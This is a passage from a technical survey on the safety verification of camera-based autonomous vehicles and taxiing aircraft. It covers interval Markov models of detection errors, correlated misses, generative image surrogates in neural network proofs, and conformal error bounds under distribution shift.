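2. For each bin, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability. This is a standard confidence interval for proportions, and its real confidence is never below the stated level. For an overall confidence of $1-\alpha$ with $m$ bins, each interval needs a confidence of $1-\alpha/m$.
3. They fit a logistic regression to all the data, which gives a smooth S-shaped curve of detection probability against distance. They then widen each interval on both sides by $\delta$, the amount by which the curve changes across the bin.

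The correction in step 2 uses the union bound again. With 42 bins of 5 m and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.88%.

Step 3 deals with the variation inside a bin. In their first experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues used a synthetic detector whose detection probability at distance $d$ metres is

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(d-35)}}.$$

In a bin from 30 to 40 m, the probability falls from 62% at the near end to 38% at the far end, with an average of 50%. With plenty of data, the confidence interval narrows around 50% and excludes the probabilities at both ends. Here $\delta$ is about 24 percentage points, so the widened interval runs from about 26% to 74% and covers every probability in the bin. Smaller bins need less widening. However, each contains fewer images, which makes its confidence interval wider, and the model takes longer to check.

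### The conservatism theorem

The theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues states that, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ over the data used to build the model,

$$P_{\min} \le P_{\text{safe}} \le P_{\max},$$

where $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the real system's probability of safety and the two bounds come from the interval MDP.

Suppose the confidence interval for a single bin contains the average detection probability in that bin. The lowest and highest detection probabilities in the bin lie on either side of this average, so if they are at most $\delta$ apart, extending the interval by $\delta$ in both directions covers them both. The union bound extends this argument to all bins at once. The discrete model of the car's motion must also allow everything the real car can do, which engineers can ensure with standard methods because the equations of motion are known.

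The method relies heavily on the assumption that $\delta$ is large enough. A logistic curve in one variable either rises or falls throughout, so it cannot represent a local dip. If a signpost hid the obstacle between 62 and 64 m, the detection probability would drop sharply there, but the fitted curve would hardly change. The confidence level doesn't account for this risk. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theory to future work.

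### Braking with a synthetic detector and with YOLO11

For the second experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues used YOLO11, a neural network for recognising objects, in the driving simulator CARLA. The obstacle was a red Toyota Prius. To build the perception model, they recorded 181,000 images during 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s. They simulated 500 braking runs, each starting 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability.

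The table compares the full method with simpler versions across different bin widths and shows when each version's computed range contained the safety probability found in simulation.

| Perception model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | All bin widths | All bin widths |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only very small bins | Only small bins |
| Point estimates | Much the same, with narrower ranges | Never |
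| Confidence band of the logistic curve | Close to the result with the true probabilities | Not for small bins |

The logistic curve worked well for the synthetic detector because that detector follows a logistic curve exactly. Using the curve alone gave wrong bounds for YOLO11, which does not follow one exactly. The full method uses the curve only for the change across a bin, so a poor fit affects it less.

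The full method's ranges were wide for large bins, and a wide range is more likely to contain the right answer. Some of the widening may be unnecessary, since 70% of it was still enough with the synthetic detector. The YOLO11 test also involved a car that crashed in two runs out of three, so the test provides little evidence about systems that fail once in 100,000 runs, where a small mistake in the model can change the answer by orders of magnitude.

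The effective sample size is also smaller than the number of images. Each of the 500 approaches produced about 362 images, or eight or nine per 5 m bin, for a total of roughly 4,300 images per bin. If these were independent, a 99.88% confidence interval around a detection rate of 50% would extend about 2.5 percentage points either way. If all the images from one approach in the same bin had the same outcome, each bin would have only 500 independent observations, and the interval would extend about 7 points either way.

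### Five misses in a row

Dependence between images is a more serious problem for the model itself than for the sample size. Both the TaxiNet model and the interval MDP assume that, at a given state, each frame's error is independent of what happened in earlier frames.

Suppose a car crashes if its detector misses an obstacle in five consecutive frames, and the miss rate is 10%. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in five given consecutive frames is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If the misses have a persistent cause, such as low sun that blinds the camera throughout 10% of approaches, the probability is 1 in 10. Between these extremes, if each miss is followed by another with probability $r$, it is $0.1\,r^4$.

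| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average misses in a row | Five misses in five frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 in 160 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 in 24 |
| 95% | 20 | 1 in 12 |
| 100% | No end | 1 in 10 |

The overall miss rate is 10% in every row, so all five detectors would have the same expected confusion matrix. The matrix does not record the order of the images, so an engineer could not tell from it which detector the car has, however much data it contained. An engineer with recordings in their original order could find out by comparing the miss rate just after a miss with the overall rate.

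Intervals around the miss rate don't solve this. If the interval runs from 8% to 12%, the interval MDP gives a probability of at most $0.12^5$, or about 1 in 40,000, for five misses in a row. But if the cause of a miss persists, the chance of another miss is close to 100%, far outside the interval. The conservatism theorem doesn't cover this case, because its proof uses the same detection probability at each visit to a state, regardless of earlier outcomes. The bounds held for YOLO11 in CARLA, so either the misses there were not very persistent or the widened intervals were wide enough to account for them.

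When a single miss is enough to cause a crash, persistence instead reduces the number of crashes, because it concentrates the misses in fewer runs. Assuming independence can therefore make the estimated crash rate too high or too low. The assumption is most dangerous for systems designed to tolerate a few bad frames, including most that filter their detections or repeat a measurement.

When TaxiNet's guard rejects a reading, the system takes another picture. This helps if the problem was a brief flicker, but the dim morning light that made the network fail in tests by Fremont and colleagues lasts much longer than ten pictures. The aircraft's shadow can also persist, because it moves with the aircraft. If the cause of a rejection always persisted, the probability of aborting at the first reading would be 17.9% instead of 3 in 100 million. Stopping on a taxiway may be safe, but an aircraft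 that stopped on nearly one run in five would be of little use.

A retake that passes may be a greater danger. In the model, it has the accuracy of a typical accepted image, with the heading correct 76% of the time. But if the glare remains and the image passes only because of a slight change in the pixels, the heading estimate may be little better than for rejected images, which was correct 42% of the time. The calculated fall in the probability of leaving the taxiway, from 21% to 14%, is therefore probably too optimistic. In the model, the aircraft also stays still while the system takes new pictures, but at 20 frames per second and 5 m/s, ten pictures take half a second and the aircraft travels 2.5 m.

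### Models that give errors a memory

Safety engineers have faced the same problem when arguing that a perception component is safe. *The missing link* (2021) notes that a component that processes single frames produces individual errors, but a hazard may require a sequence of them. For instance, a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position can misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it. The paper proposes a safety argument with a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the sequence using the probabilities of the single-frame errors. The expression can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may cause several errors in a row.

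A Markov model can also account for recent outcomes by including them in its state. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) did this for an earlier version of the braking system in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*. The car treated an obstacle as detected if the network had detected it in at least two of the last three frames. The model's detection probability depended on the distance, in 10 m bins, and on the last three outcomes. The outcomes were included because weather and similar car positions make consecutive detections alike. Three outcomes can occur in eight combinations, so 20 distance bins require 160 probabilities instead of 20.

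The car crashed in 20 of 300 simulated braking runs. The model gave a more cautious estimate of safety than the simulations, partly because it treated the car's motion coarsely. Its detection probabilities were point estimates without confidence intervals. The 2025 model includes the intervals but omits the memory. Combining them would be possible in principle, but 42 bins with eight histories each would need 336 intervals, each at 99.985% confidence, and some histories would occur in very few frames.

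Collisions can depend more on how long a detector loses an obstacle than on how often it does. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, running the open-source driving software Apollo in a simulator. They replaced the sensors with a two-state Markov chain that switched between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead, and varied the share of time in each state and the average time before switching, up to 10 seconds. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the longest miss had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each miss was short.

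Frequent short errors were harmful when a pedestrian crossed the road, although the car following another vehicle had coped with them well. In the pedestrian test, the software detected the person in every frame but sometimes lost track and treated them as a new object. When this happened in nearly half the frames, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the crossing and failed to brake.

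*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same kind of chain to real recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. The probability of detecting an object depends on its position, how much of it is visible and whether the system detected it in the previous frame. In 500 simulated runs with a jaywalking pedestrian, a car using only the front camera came within 1 m of the pedestrian 99.2% of the time, while a car using only lidar never did. The two detected the pedestrian at similar rates, and Piazzoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the camera's large position errors. However, their model draws each frame's position error independently of the previous one, so it cannot represent a camera that places a pedestrian too far to the left for two seconds.

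Some other models include errors that depend on earlier errors. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews methods that predict each error from the previous one, and recurrent neural networks that capture dependence over longer periods. These methods are meant to generate realistic simulations and don't provide bounds like those of an interval MDP.

A memory of a few frames is also a poor substitute for knowing what causes the perception errors when that cause lasts for the whole run. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's failure probability over 40 steps is at most 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark, for an aircraft that very probably starts centred and straight. A model that resamples the lighting at every step gives 31%, which is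 ten times too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

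## Generative models that stand in for the camera

A generative surrogate replaces only the camera and leaves the perception network in the proof. It is an image generator $g$, with the state $x$ and a few hidden variables $z$ as its inputs. Joined to the perception network $n$ and the controller $k$, it forms a single function:

$$u = k(n(g(x,z))).$$

For the taxiing aircraft with two hidden variables, this function has four inputs and one output, the steering angle. The image becomes an internal layer of a larger network, so nobody has to define the set of all images that look like a runway. The verifier needs only a range for each of the four inputs, and existing tools can handle such networks. The proof covers the images the generator can produce, so its value depends on how closely they match the camera's.

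### Training a generator for one stretch of runway

Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 along 200 m of a runway. The aircraft's position was random, up to 11 m from the centre line, with a heading error of up to 30°. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, as Julian and colleagues had done, and shifted its brightness so that the pixel values averaged 0.5.

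Their generator is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that trains two networks against each other. A discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated, and training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the state. The two hidden variables, which ranged from −1 to 1 in training, represent whatever the state leaves out. This is mainly the distance along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

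The first generator had convolutional layers, which most verification tools could not process. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce the first generator's images. They also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only views between the dashes, a common GAN failure called mode collapse. A proof based on that network would not have covered the views that include a dash.

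The generator often produced images with artefacts near the ends of the hidden variables' range, so Katz and colleagues restricted both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the original area. This restriction is safe only if every real image still has a generated counterpart, because a missing realistic image can make the proof's conclusion false. Extra images, as in any over-approximation, can only make the proof fail.

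### A proof over 16,384 cells

The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway has four steps.

1. A grid divides the states into 128 by 128 cells, each 0.17 m wide and 0.47° high.
2. For each cell, a verifier computes the lowest and highest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted hidden variables. It keeps splitting the inputs until the result is accurate to 0.0001.
3. The equations of motion turn these angles into a box of possible next states, and the method records every cell that the box touches.
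4. The method marks all cells beyond the runway edge as failures. It then marks every cell that can lead to a marked one, and repeats this until there are no more to mark.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway, as long as the generator's images are the only ones that occur. The unmarked cells cover every position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. In the inconclusive cells, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outward, probably with no room to turn back.

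Katz and colleagues also computed reachable sets for an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°. The sets shrink towards the centre line and reach the invariant mentioned earlier after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays near the centre line from then on.

### Several steps in one network

The cell method adds states that the aircraft can't reach. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) trace the excess to two sources. Within a step, the method treats the heading and the steering angle as independent, which also enlarged the box in the first worked example. Between steps, it rounds the result outward to whole cells.

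Their first remedy, composition, attaches the equations of motion to the joined network so that the verifier tracks how the next state depends on the current one. Their second, unrolling, chains several copies of the whole loop into one larger network and rounds to cells only at the end. Each extra step adds another generator, controller and set of hidden variables.

| Taxiing aircraft | Original method | Composition | Composition and two-step unrolling |
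|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final invariant | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Seconds until the set stops changing | 22 | 22 | 26 |
| Computing time in machine-hours | Not given | 51 | 3,955 |

The final set shrank from 4% of the state space to 1.5%, but the two-step version took the equivalent of 165 days on one machine. In this comparison, the original method took 22 seconds to converge, rather than the 16 seconds that Katz and colleagues reported.

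Rounding adds more error when the controller acts more often. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle, using cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A car in the farthest and slowest cell moves at most 1.5 cm in one control step of 0.05 seconds. The reachable set then extends slightly into the next cell, and the method continues from that whole cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the real car has moved no more than 1.5 m.

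At 20 control steps per second, the one-step method could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations showed that another 3,463 cells were unsafe, leaving 3,868 undecided. When the controller ran at five steps per second, it performed slightly worse in simulation, but the three-step method left only 3.5% of the cells undecided.

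The taxiing result benefits from the same effect. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that the taxiing controller steers only once per second, so the aircraft travels 5 m between commands. They analyse the limiting case of continuous steering. Their method replaces the joined network near each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, which standard reachability tools can process.

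The braking study used images of up to 32 by 32 colour pixels, 24 times as many values as in the taxiing images, and a network with transformer layers. However, the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each of the four hidden variables. In training, these variables followed a standard normal distribution, so the proofs cover only about four in a billion random draws. Cai and colleagues show real and generated images side by side but give no measure of the difference, and they state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

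### Distance to the nearest generated image

Katz and colleagues propose a recall measure to judge how well their generator covers the real images. For each training image $y_i$, recorded at state $x_i$, they compute the distance to the nearest generated image,

$$d_i = \min_{z} \|y_i - g(x_i, z)\|_2.$$

The recall at a limit $r$ is the share of training images with $d_i \le r$. A neural network verifier solves the minimisation, so the distances do not depend on a search happening to find the minimum. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black, or to changing all 128 pixels by about 0.09 each.

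The measure works well for comparing generators. The network that copied the first generator had clearly smaller distances than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match showed the edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the worst match from the network with mode collapse lacked large parts of the centre-line dashes.

The measure is much weaker evidence of conformance. The test images are the generator's training images, so the distances may be larger for new images, even on the same stretch of runway. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by testing on held-out frames. Katz and colleagues also leave other weather and times of day to future work, so high recall wouldn't show that the generator covers an image taken at dusk.

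Recall also does not give a probability for a run, since a rate per image does not show how the bad images are spread across runs. Even with 100% recall, the proof would cover only the generated images, not the real images that lie up to a distance $r$ from them.

### How a small pixel distance can reverse the steering

The distance also compares pixels, while safety depends on what the controller does. Suppose a simple network estimates the aircraft's position as a weighted sum of the image's 128 pixels, where half of the weights are $+2$ m and half are $-2$ m per unit of brightness. The aircraft is 2 m off the line and parallel to it, and the heading estimate is exact, so the taxiing controller steers by −0.74° per metre of estimated distance from the line. The table shows two ways a generated image could differ from the real one.

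| Difference between the images | Pixel distance | Position estimate | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 m | −1.48° (towards the line) |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 1.13 | 2 m | −1.48° (towards the line) |
| Pixels with positive weights darker by 0.01, the others brighter by 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.56 m | 0.41° (away from the line) |

The general brightening is ten times larger in pixel distance than the faint pattern, but it has no effect because the weights cancel. The faint pattern moves the estimate by $128 \times 0.01 \times 2 = 2.56$ m and makes the aircraft steer the wrong way. A recall limit of 0.5 would accept the image with this dangerous pattern and reject the harmless brightened image.

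The real taxiing network has a similar weakness. Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off the runway by changing each pixel of the network's input by up to 0.035, and Katz and colleagues later verified the same network. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.035 moves the image a distance of only 0.4. A generator's errors are unlikely to form the worst possible pattern, but the recall measure can't rule it out.

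### Widening every image by the gap

A proof can allow for the gap by accepting every image close to a generated one. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that

$$\sup_{x,e}\,\inf_{z}\,\|c(x,e) - g(x,z)\| \le \varepsilon.$$

In words, at every state and in every environment, some generated image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. If the verifier widens each generated image by $\varepsilon$, the widened set contains the real image, so set conformance holds and the substitution argument applies.

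They call the resulting guarantee semi-probabilistic because it samples the starting states but covers the worst case over the hidden variables. Of $N$ random starting states, let $V$ be the number from which the verifier proves that the vehicle stays in its lane for a given number of steps. With confidence $1-\delta$, the probability that a new starting state is safe is then at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

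The study used 2,000 starting states. If all of them pass, the formula gives a lower bound of 95.6% on the pass rate, at 99.9% confidence. The calculation used earlier for the 66 clean test runs would give a bound above 99.6%, so the formula's bound is conservative when there are few failures.

The weak point is $\varepsilon$. Ma and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft, a simulated car and a small physical car in a model city, but they report no measured $\varepsilon$ for any of the three generators. They made the physical car's generator by fine-tuning the simulated car's generator on only 400 hand-labelled photographs. The assumption has to hold for every state and environment, so test images could refute it, but even a large set could not establish it.

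A realistic $\varepsilon$ may also be too large for a proof. Even if a generator reproduced the taxiing images perfectly, allowing each pixel to vary by up to 0.035 would include the attack by Julian and colleagues, so no sound method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from that starting point. Ma and colleagues address this by training the controller to be easier to verify. Their training penalises wide bounds on the vehicle's path and returns more often to starting states where the bounds are poor.

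### Reconstructed scenes as camera models

Replacing the GAN with a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real place can also reduce the image gap. Geometry then determines how the camera's position affects the image, so the generator doesn't have to learn that relationship from examples.

*Abstract Rendering*, whose loose pixel bounds appeared earlier, applies this idea to scenes made of coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. To draw an image, a program projects each blob onto the image plane, calculates how strongly it covers each pixel and blends the colours from front to back. Li and colleagues compute these bounds by passing a range of camera positions through each of these steps.

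Sorting the blobs by depth is the most obvious problem. If the camera can move enough to change which blob is in front, a simple bound may count several blobs as the front one and allow an impossibly bright pixel. Li and colleagues instead compare each pair of blobs, which gives the same image for a fixed camera but tighter bounds for a moving one. In a three-blob example, this lowered the upper bound on one pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575. The highest value found by random sampling was 0.574.

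Large scenes remain difficult. In a garden reconstructed from real images, a small sideways movement of the camera gave an average gap of 1.10 between the bounds, compared with 0.08 found by sampling. Dividing the range of camera positions into smaller parts narrows the gap only slowly. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41, compared with 0.18 found by sampling, and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

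In a later version of the work, Li and colleagues feed the pixel bounds into neural networks that classify images or estimate the camera's position. In their presentation, they call this pipeline open-loop, meaning it checks the network's output over a range of views but does not follow a vehicle from one step to the next.

These bounds also apply to rendered images, which can differ from photographs of the same view. *QuantileGS* (2026) addresses that difference with conformal bounds on the colour errors of Gaussian splats seen from new viewpoints. In principle, an engineer could add this error bound to the range of rendered colours, but the resulting range would be even wider.

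Some safety filters for camera-based controllers also use neural radiance fields, which store a scene's colours and densities in a neural network. According to Ma and colleagues, these filters accept or reject individual actions and give no formal guarantee about the controller itself.

### Matching actions and trajectories

Santa Cruz and colleagues criticise GAN surrogates because engineers build them separately from the controller, so the images may not preserve what the controller needs. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, include the controller in the generator's training. If $C$ is a controller that maps an image $y$ directly to an action and $\hat y = g(x)$ is the generated image, training minimises

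$$L = L_{\text{pixels}}(y, \hat y) + \lambda\,\|C(\hat y) - C(y)\|^2.$$

The first term compares pixels and gives more weight to dark ones, because the important objects in these scenes are usually darker than the background. The second term penalises a generated image that leads to a different action.

The generator has no hidden variables, so it produces exactly one image for each state. Geng and colleagues argue that hidden variables enlarge the reachable sets and that their range is hard to choose because they have no physical meaning.

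To measure the remaining gap, they run the real loop and the loop with the world model from the same starting state. The score for each pair of runs is the largest difference between the two trajectories at any step, summed over the state variables. They then use a conformal bound $\Delta$ on these scores to widen the world model's reachable sets. A new run of the real system stays inside the widened sets with probability at least 95%.

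They tested this on three standard control tasks, using 96-by-96-pixel greyscale images: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), Mountain Car, and swinging a pendulum upright. Each task required the system to be in a goal region after 20 steps. A starting cell counts as successful if all 100 runs sampled from it reached the goal, and the last two rows give the share of successful cells that the method certified.

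| | CartPole | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta$ for a conditional GAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| $\Delta$ for the world model trained on pixels only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| $\Delta$ for the world model trained on pixels and actions | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Successful cells certified without $\Delta$ | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| Successful cells certified with $\Delta$ | 13% | 94% | 65% |

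The CartPole goal is to keep the pole within 12° (0.209 radians) of vertical. A $\Delta$ of 0.093 radians takes 5.3° off each side, so the world model's reachable set has to fit within 6.7° of vertical. The GAN's $\Delta$ of 1.472 is larger than the 0.209 allowance, so it could not certify any cell. The same is true for the pendulum, which has to end within 0.15 radians of upright.

Unstable systems also magnify small errors. Suppose the world model's action shifts the next state by the same small amount $e$ in the same direction at every step. If the system multiplies existing deviations by 1.1 at each step, the trajectories are $57e$ apart after 20 steps. If it multiplies them by 0.9, they are less than $9e$ apart. A generator accurate enough for a stable vehicle may therefore be too inaccurate for an unstable one.

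Adding actions to the training reduced $\Delta$ by 9% to 24%. The larger improvement over the GAN may partly reflect the choice of test problems. In these simulators the state completely determines the image, so the GAN's hidden variables have nothing to represent. On a runway, the same position and heading can produce an image with or without a centre-line dash, in sun or in shade, and a generator that produces one image per state can show only one of these. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

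A revised version of the paper omits the conformal bound, states that the certificates hold only for the loop with the world model, and leaves transfer to the real system for future work. It focuses on computing tighter reachable sets. It finds that the generator and the controller network cause 67% to 78% of the excess in these sets on average, and the equations of motion cause the rest. With a limit of 400 seconds, the new method left 1% of the starting set undecided in Mountain Car and 4% in Pendulum. With four uncertain quantities and a limit of 800 seconds, it left 8% undecided in CartPole and 56% in a braking system.

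### Which gap to bound

An engineer can bound the difference between real and generated images, between the resulting actions, or between the resulting trajectories.

| Gap | Evidence needed | After a change of controller |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Labelled images | The bound still applies |
| Actions | Labelled images or recorded runs | Recalculate from stored images; a probability per run needs new runs |
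| Trajectories | Paired runs of the real and simplified loops | Record new runs |

An image bound is the easiest to reuse but usually the most conservative, because it has to allow for the worst pattern of pixel changes of a given size. In the weighted-sum example, a pixel distance of 1.13 could move the position estimate by up to 25.6 m, although the actual brightening didn't move it at all. A trajectory bound counts only differences that affect the vehicle, but it applies only to one controller, one distribution of starting states and one run length.

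As a compromise, the engineer could bound the error in the controller's actions by scoring each recorded run by its largest action gap and computing a conformal bound from the scores. The engineer would then add a disturbance of up to that size to the controller's output. The reachable-set calculation would show how the errors build up and, unlike a trajectory bound, which states allow them to grow. The probability would still apply to a whole run.

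If the vehicle reaches its goal in every real run, an engineer can claim a high probability of success directly, without a generator or a proof. With a trajectory bound and reachable sets, the engineer can use the same runs for any number of safety questions at once, including ones nobody had thought of when recording them. This is possible because the 5% risk belongs to a single event, a run that leaves the widened sets.

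However, the theorem guarantees only that at most 5% of all runs start in a certified cell and then miss the goal. The 95% does not apply to each starting cell separately. CartPole has 3,600 cells, so if the starting states are uniformly distributed, every run from 180 of those cells (5%) could break the bound without contradicting the theorem.

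## How a change in the images invalidates a measured error bound

A conformal bound's 95% guarantee applies to a new run only if that run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Models built from error counts need a similar condition. The TaxiNet study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent draws from it. If the distribution changes, the reachable-set calculation is still correct, but the error limits it starts from may be too low.

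### Four changes and the premises they break

The errors in a run depend on the starting state, the environment, the camera and the controller. A change in any of them can make new runs differ from the calibration runs.

| Change | Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| New light, weather or place | Calibration under cloud, then landing into low sun | The environment varies as it did during calibration |
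| Simulator to real camera | Calibration on rendered images | The same state and environment produce the same image |
| New controller or planner | A retuned controller takes corners wider | The vehicle visits the same states equally often |
| Hidden cause that lasts a whole run | All calibration runs recorded on one clear afternoon | Each run draws its own cause, from the mix that occurs in use |

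These changes can reinforce one another. Dim light makes a network less accurate, the larger errors push the vehicle off its usual path, and the unfamiliar views there cause even larger errors.

A hidden cause such as weather doesn't invalidate the error bound if the weather for each calibration run is drawn independently from the same mix the system will meet in use. The ranking argument fails when runs share a cause. For example, if an engineer records 1,500 runs on one clear afternoon, the data include 1,500 samples of starting positions but only one sample of the weather.

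The same problem can arise while the system is in use. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that a weather condition lasts for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so the conditions a car meets are not a random draw from that data. Suppose 10% of calibration runs took place at night, and the bound covers every daytime run but only half of the night runs. Its overall coverage is 95%, as intended, but its coverage for night runs is 50%, so a vehicle driven only at night would have 50% coverage overall.

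### Blurred calibration runs

A change between training and calibration does not affect the guarantee, because the ranking argument makes no assumption about the training data. In their Mountain Car experiment, for example, Geng and colleagues trained the network on sharp images with different levels of contrast and added blur only afterwards, to imitate sensor noise or poor lighting. They describe this as a test under distribution shift, and the blurred images did differ from the training images.

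The calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the two sets were exchangeable, and measured coverage stayed close to the 95% target. The blur caused large errors on some parts of the track, but the limits allowed for them because the calibration runs included those errors.

The experiment does not show what happens if the blur appears only after calibration. Suppose calibration on sharp images gave an error bound of 0.02, and blur then raised the largest error in a typical run to 0.05. Most runs would exceed the bound, but the verifier would still compute the same reachable sets, so its output would not reveal the problem.

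Calibration accounts for a change in the images by loosening the bound, which can make the system impractical. Taylor and colleagues calibrated an object detector to miss at most 20% of objects on average. When they calibrated it separately on night images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, it again met this limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

### How much coverage a change can cost

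Let $P$ be the distribution of whole runs during calibration and $Q$ the distribution in use, where a run is the full sequence of true states and perception errors. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any single event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The loss of coverage follows in three steps.

1. Take the error limits $H$ as fixed, and let $A$ be the event that a run respects them throughout, so $\|v_t\| \le H(x_t)$ at every step.
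2. If the limits have coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under the calibration conditions, then $P(A) \ge 1-\alpha$.
3. By the definition of the distance, $Q(A) \ge P(A) - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$, so

$$Q(A) \ge 1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

The vehicle stays inside its reachable sets whenever its errors stay within the limits, so the same lower bound applies to the probability that it stays inside those sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the corresponding result for the ordinary conformal guarantee, which averages over calibration sets.

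A conformal bound on a single score per run has almost no extra coverage to offset this loss. Lindemann and colleagues note that, for continuous scores, its average coverage is at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. With 1,500 calibration runs and a 5% risk, that maximum is 95.07%, barely above the guaranteed 95%.

Small differences at each step add up over a run. Suppose the starting states have the same distribution as before, and that at every step, for any history of the run, the old and new error distributions are at most 0.001 apart. If one run in each setting starts from the same state and the two have matched so far, their next errors can be paired so that they match with probability at least 0.999. The runs therefore match for all of 90 steps with probability at least $0.999^{90} \approx 0.914$. The distance between the run distributions is then at most about 0.086, so a 95% guarantee falls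 to about 86%.

The table shows how much of an original 95% guarantee remains for the 90 steps of Mountain Car and the 320 images of a 16-second taxi run.

| Difference per step | 90 steps | 320 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| 0.001 | 86.4% | 67.6% |
| 0.01 | 35.5% | None |

A difference of 0.001 is hard to detect. It could mean that the network makes a certain mistake in 1.1% of images instead of 1%. Under the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), an engineer would need about 160,000 independent images from each setting to tell these rates apart.

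The condition "for any given history" is essential. If bad images were concentrated in a few runs and are now spread across all of them, far fewer runs conform, but comparing only the error rates at each step might show no difference.

The formula gives only a lower limit on coverage, and actual coverage can be higher. In the day and night example, if the share of night runs rises from 10% to 30%, actual coverage falls from 95% to 85%. The distance between the old and new distributions can be as large as 0.2, so the formula guarantees only 75%. If errors became much smaller in the new setting, the distance could be close to 1 while coverage rose to 100%.

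The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, can give a tighter limit on the loss of coverage than the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) limits the loss by this distance because, with one score per run, coverage depends only on how often the score is at or below the bound. Suppose the new scores follow the old distribution but are rounded to the nearest millimetre. The total variation distance is 1, because an unrounded score is almost never a whole number of millimetres. If the scores typically vary by many centimetres, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is tiny, and so is the loss of coverage.

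### Why the distance concerns errors and not images

Comparing the old and new images directly usually gives a useless result. Suppose one pixel in the camera fails and stays black. If that pixel was almost never completely black during calibration, the distance between the old and new image distributions is close to 1, and the formula guarantees nothing. But the network may hardly use that pixel, so its errors may be much the same as before.

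Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that the loss of coverage can be bounded using only the prediction errors. This bound is always at least as tight as one that uses the full data, because applying the same function to two sets of data can't move their distributions further apart. It can be much tighter for high-dimensional data such as images, especially when the change affects features that the predictor ignores. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly notes that a robot's loss of coverage depends on how the distribution of its error states changes, whatever causes the change. For instance, a robot that starts farther from its obstacles may keep nearly the same coverage.

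The result of Barber and colleagues also covers calibration runs from different conditions. For each calibration run, a distance measures how much it matters if that run and the new one swap places, and the loss is at most the average of these distances. If 300 of 1,500 independent runs come from a season with nothing in common with the present one, and the other 1,200 match present conditions, the loss is at most $300/1501$, or about 20 percentage points.

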